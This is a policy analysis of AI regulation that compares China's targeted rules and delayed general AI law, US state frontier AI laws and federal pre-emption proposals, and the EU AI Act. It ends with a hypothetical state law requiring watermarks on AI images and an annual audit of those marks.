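Governments can reuse definitions, administrative systems, technical specifications and officials' experience, but some of these are much easier to move than others.

Reusing a definition from an earlier rule takes almost no effort. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, reuse the 2021 test of whether a service could influence public opinion. But a definition written for one problem may fit the next one badly. The 2022 rules covered only services provided over the internet, so they missed generative AI that runs offline. This gap was one of the reasons officials drafted new rules within months.

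An administrative system takes more work to set up, so reusing it saves more. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes how the 2023 rules directed companies to use the filing procedure from the 2021 rules. Reuse can also multiply paperwork. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, each for a different algorithm. A system that is easy to reuse may also do little good, and Sheehan concedes that regulators may not find the information in the filings useful.

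Technical specifications are also easy to copy, and they can be durable. China's 2025 standard, for example, kept nearly all the figures from its 2024 chatbot tests.

Officials' experience is the hardest part to copy. When staff of the Cyberspace Administration of China first met companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' representatives fell back on metaphors. Such meetings helped officials discover what they didn't know and whom they needed to hire. But the agency's expertise is in online content, which would help it much less with self-driving cars. A foreign government that copies the filing form can't copy that expertise with it. Narrow rules don't guarantee that officials will learn, either, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows.

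### China's general law, three years later

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft AI law. Sheehan thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024 and that revisions would take another six to eighteen months. By August 2023, contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) were analysing an expert proposal, a model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The model law has no legal force, but it would create a dedicated AI regulator and a licence for high-risk activities.

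China's government had published no official draft of an AI law by mid-2026, according to The Legal 500, although the national legislature had included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the cabinet planned in May to accelerate work on a comprehensive law. The legislature's plan for the year was only to step up research, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*.

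In the latest official statement, on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" law and to draw on the country's experience of governing AI so far. Caixin's report on the speech, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), notes that China still had no unified national AI law.

Observers disagree about what the delay means. The legal guide Chambers describes a move away from earlier plans for a standalone law. A Chinese scholar cited by Geopolitechs reads the changed official wording as an attempt to coordinate a top-level law with laws on data, algorithms and particular applications. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defend introducing targeted rules first and a comprehensive law once the "necessary conditions" are in place. Their defence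 is hard to test because any delay can be explained by saying that the conditions are not yet in place.

The delay counts against Sheehan's timetable, but it is weaker evidence against the tools being reusable, because officials have kept reusing them. It also suggests that good narrow rules may make a general law less urgent, a possibility Sheehan's argument leaves out. Chinese regulators can already demand filings, require tests and labels, and take a chatbot offline. They also keep adding rules, including one on AI companions that took effect in July 2026. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, so some of the general principles are now in an existing statute.

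Targeted rules can't completely replace a general law. A ministry's own rules can normally set fines of no more than 100,000 yuan. Zhi and Dai want to move the rules on registration, transparency and security assessments into higher-level legislation to make them easier to enforce. They also want clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, which a registry can't determine.

The Chinese record therefore supports the claim that narrow rules help officials write more narrow rules, but it doesn't show that they lead to a general law. No one can know how quickly China would have written its later rules without the registry.

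### How American states copied each other

California, New York and Illinois share the main definitions in their frontier AI laws, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and, for large developers, $500 million in revenue. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan used much of the same material in the *Great American AI Act*, a federal discussion draft of June 2026. Its sections on frontier models "borrow heavily" from the state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the four texts in detail.

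| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | Every six months, by a licensed verifier |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

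Legislators have added to these parts as they copied them. Illinois copied California's framework duty and added an auditor. The June draft would have gone further by having the verifier also judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate and requiring the government to license verifiers. Virginia also considered a licensing system, but passed a law that only orders a study of one.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes several fixes to the state model. The federal government would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would address the worry that Illinois auditors will have to check commitments too vague to violate. The bill also defines a large developer partly by whether it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so a small laboratory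 owned by a big retailer would no longer count as large merely because of the retailer's revenue.

American experience only partly fits Sheehan's argument. The states reused definitions and duties, but each has its own agency, and they share no registry or pool of experienced officials. The audit clause also came from a fairly broad bill, California's failed SB 1047, rather than a narrow rule. The early deepfake laws led to marking requirements, but no state yet requires audits of the marks.

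### When federal rules can count in Illinois

Section 17 of SB 315 allows a developer to meet the Illinois requirements by complying with a federal regime. The state's emergency management agency must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets these conditions:

- Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones, or stricter.
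- Its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways.
- It requires independent third-party audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, under requirements at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois.

The fourth condition is a concession, because the federal regime doesn't have to require reports to Illinois itself. The audit condition is broader in one respect than the state's own audit, which doesn't cover the duty to report incidents.

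Under the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that wants to use this route declares its intention to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standards, and any failure to meet them violates the Illinois Act. The state can therefore use a federal standard and keep its own authority over the developer.

No federal regime described so far seems to qualify. The White House Accord is a set of voluntary promises with no duty to report incidents, and the June executive order provides for testing but not audits. The June draft would have required audits, but its 15-day reporting deadline is much longer than the 72 hours allowed in Illinois, so the agency might well have rejected it. The *FRONTIER Act* might qualify, but it would also override the Illinois audit and reporting rules, so Section 17 would have little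 effect. Section 17 is most useful if the federal government adopts demanding rules and lets the states keep theirs.

### The European Union's opposite order

Starting with narrow rules doesn't guarantee that the technical detail arrives early. China's narrow rules required companies to add hidden marks from January 2023, but the standard that specified the metadata field took effect only in September 2025. The EU passed its general law in 2024 and finished the code of practice on marking in June 2026, 53 days before the marking duty began, which gave companies the detail in advance but little time to prepare.

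A general law can also limit what the writers of its detailed rules may require, which is why the EU AI Act's code of practice on marking AI-generated content only encourages model suppliers to mark it. Detailed rules can also delay the law itself. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems because the supporting standards were not ready.

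Because the EU began with a general law, the main parts of its rules fit together from the start. "Provider" and "deployer" have the same meanings across the AI Act, and the same authorities can enforce different duties. But the EU still had to add a narrow ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes, and other countries that start with a general law will probably need targeted rules later too. Likewise, China's targeted rules have left questions for a general law to answer.

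### Conflicting duties and gaps

Following the strictest rule removes many of the conflicts that companies often complain a collection of narrow rules will create. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. One picture can also carry both an "AIGC" field for China and a signed C2PA record for Europe.

Some conflicts are harder to avoid. A Chinese platform must write its name and a reference number into the metadata of AI-generated uploads. If a picture already has a C2PA record, this may change a part of the file covered by the record's hash. A viewer in Europe would then see a warning instead of a valid history. The platform could prevent this by signing a new record, but the Chinese rules don't require it to. A general law in each place wouldn't solve the problem, because China and Europe would still have to agree on a format.

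Narrow rules also leave gaps between applications. China fills these gaps by issuing more rules, as it did for AI companions and has proposed for digital virtual humans. This can work well, but the new rule usually comes only after a product has spread. Sheehan notes that Chinese regulators accept some confusion among companies in order to keep up with the technology. A general duty to assess serious risks could cover a new product from its first day, and a targeted rule could add the details once officials understand the harm.

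### Early numbers that are hard to change

The threshold of 10^26 operations shows how a technical choice can outlast the rule it came from. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but all three state laws and both of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals use the same threshold.

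Copying a familiar computing-power threshold makes compliance simpler, but nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that threshold. As training methods improve, developers may reach the same capabilities with less computing power. The *FRONTIER Act* would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by rule, but the summary lists no power to lower it. If the official cannot lower it, a dangerous model trained with half that computing power would stay outside the law until Congress acted. In Illinois, the agency can only recommend changes, in yearly reports that start in 2029.

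Legislators can avoid this problem by letting officials adjust a threshold in either direction, provided they publish their reasons and give the public a chance to comment. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission amend its computing threshold. Companies would have less certainty, but a notice period before each change could give them time to adapt.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. The narrower June 2026 draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. The boundary is unclear for a law that affects both, such as a chatbot rule that forces a company to retrain its model.

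Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In a statement from his office, Congressman Jay Obernolte defends a uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the pre-emption clause and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

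Pre-emption may preserve some of what the states have built. If the *FRONTIER Act* passed, a version of the Illinois audit would apply nationwide. But states could no longer try improvements, such as assigning auditors at random, when nobody yet knows which design works best. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft but thought that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". That seems a reasonable compromise, especially if the federal law sets a minimum and lets states require stricter audits.

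The June draft would have removed some existing marking rules instead of reusing them. It would have pre-empted some of California's SB 942 and asked the federal standards agency, NIST, to develop voluntary standards in its place, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* appears to leave SB 942 in place, because Section 9 covers only rules on catastrophic risk.

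None of these proposals is close to settled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

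### Free speech and compelled labels

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things, including on a label. Courts apply this limit less strictly to advertising. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertisements, provided that the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. Political satire gets much stronger protection than advertising.

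California's AB 2839, an election deepfake law, required labels even on parody. In October 2024, the federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* blocked most of the law, finding that it restricted speech far more than necessary, but left in place a requirement for spoken notices on audio-only material. He struck down the law in August 2025. He also struck down a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, on the ground that federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

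These rulings leave room for some marking. A hidden record is a factual statement about the company's own product, so it should be easier to defend than a large notice over a joke. China's compulsory visible labels would be much harder to adopt in the United States than its metadata field.

Audit laws could face a related challenge, because they require companies to publish documents about their own risks. In September 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech. The court held that this forced them to express opinions on controversial questions. An AI developer might argue that having to publish a safety framework does the same. A state would find it easier to defend requiring facts in an audit report, such as whether the developer ran a promised test, than requiring the developer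 to explain which risks are acceptable.

### A hypothetical marking law with an annual audit

Suppose a US state wants image generators to mark their output and an independent auditor to check the marks every year. No law requires both, but the legislature could take most of the text from existing laws and codes.

| Part | Source | What the state would copy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | California's SB 942 | Generators with more than a million monthly users |
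| Technical test | EU code of practice | Detection after ordinary changes, such as compression and cropping |
| Auditor rule | Illinois SB 315, Section 10(d) | No financial interest in the company; no pay that depends on the result |
| Report | Illinois SB 315, Section 10(d) | Methods, material deviations and whether the company "substantially complied"; a redacted copy published within 30 days |
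| Penalty | California's SB 942 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

The parts would need some adjustment. The Illinois auditor has a right to "materials", so the new law should add a right to use the generator and its detector. SB 942 already requires a free public detector, which makes this easier. The legislature might also exempt companies with little revenue from the annual audit, since a free app can have a million users and hardly any income.

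Suppose an auditor tests a company under this law. The auditor generates 1,000 images from prompts drawn at random from a large set, then runs the detector on altered copies. The detector finds the mark in 990 images after compression, in 930 after light cropping and in 610 after cropping to a quarter of the picture. The auditor also tests 1,000 genuine photographs, and the detector wrongly reports a mark in four of them.

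The auditor can describe all of this precisely but can't say whether the company complied, because neither SB 942 nor the EU code sets a pass mark. One auditor might accept 610 out of 1,000 because the cropping was severe, while another might reject it because people often crop pictures that heavily. They could also disagree about whether a 0.4 percent false positive rate is acceptable.

The 90 percent pass mark in China's chatbot tests measures the share of acceptable answers, which has nothing to do with how people edit pictures. If the state borrowed that figure anyway, the company would fail on heavy cropping. If the company failed and took 100 days to fix the watermark, it would owe $500,000 for a single continuing violation. Without a pass mark, it could argue in court that it had never broken the law.

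The missing part is therefore the benchmark, which the EU code also lacks. The *FRONTIER Act* would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The legislature could borrow this provision too by setting a similar deadline for the benchmark, and could delay the first audits until officials have published it.
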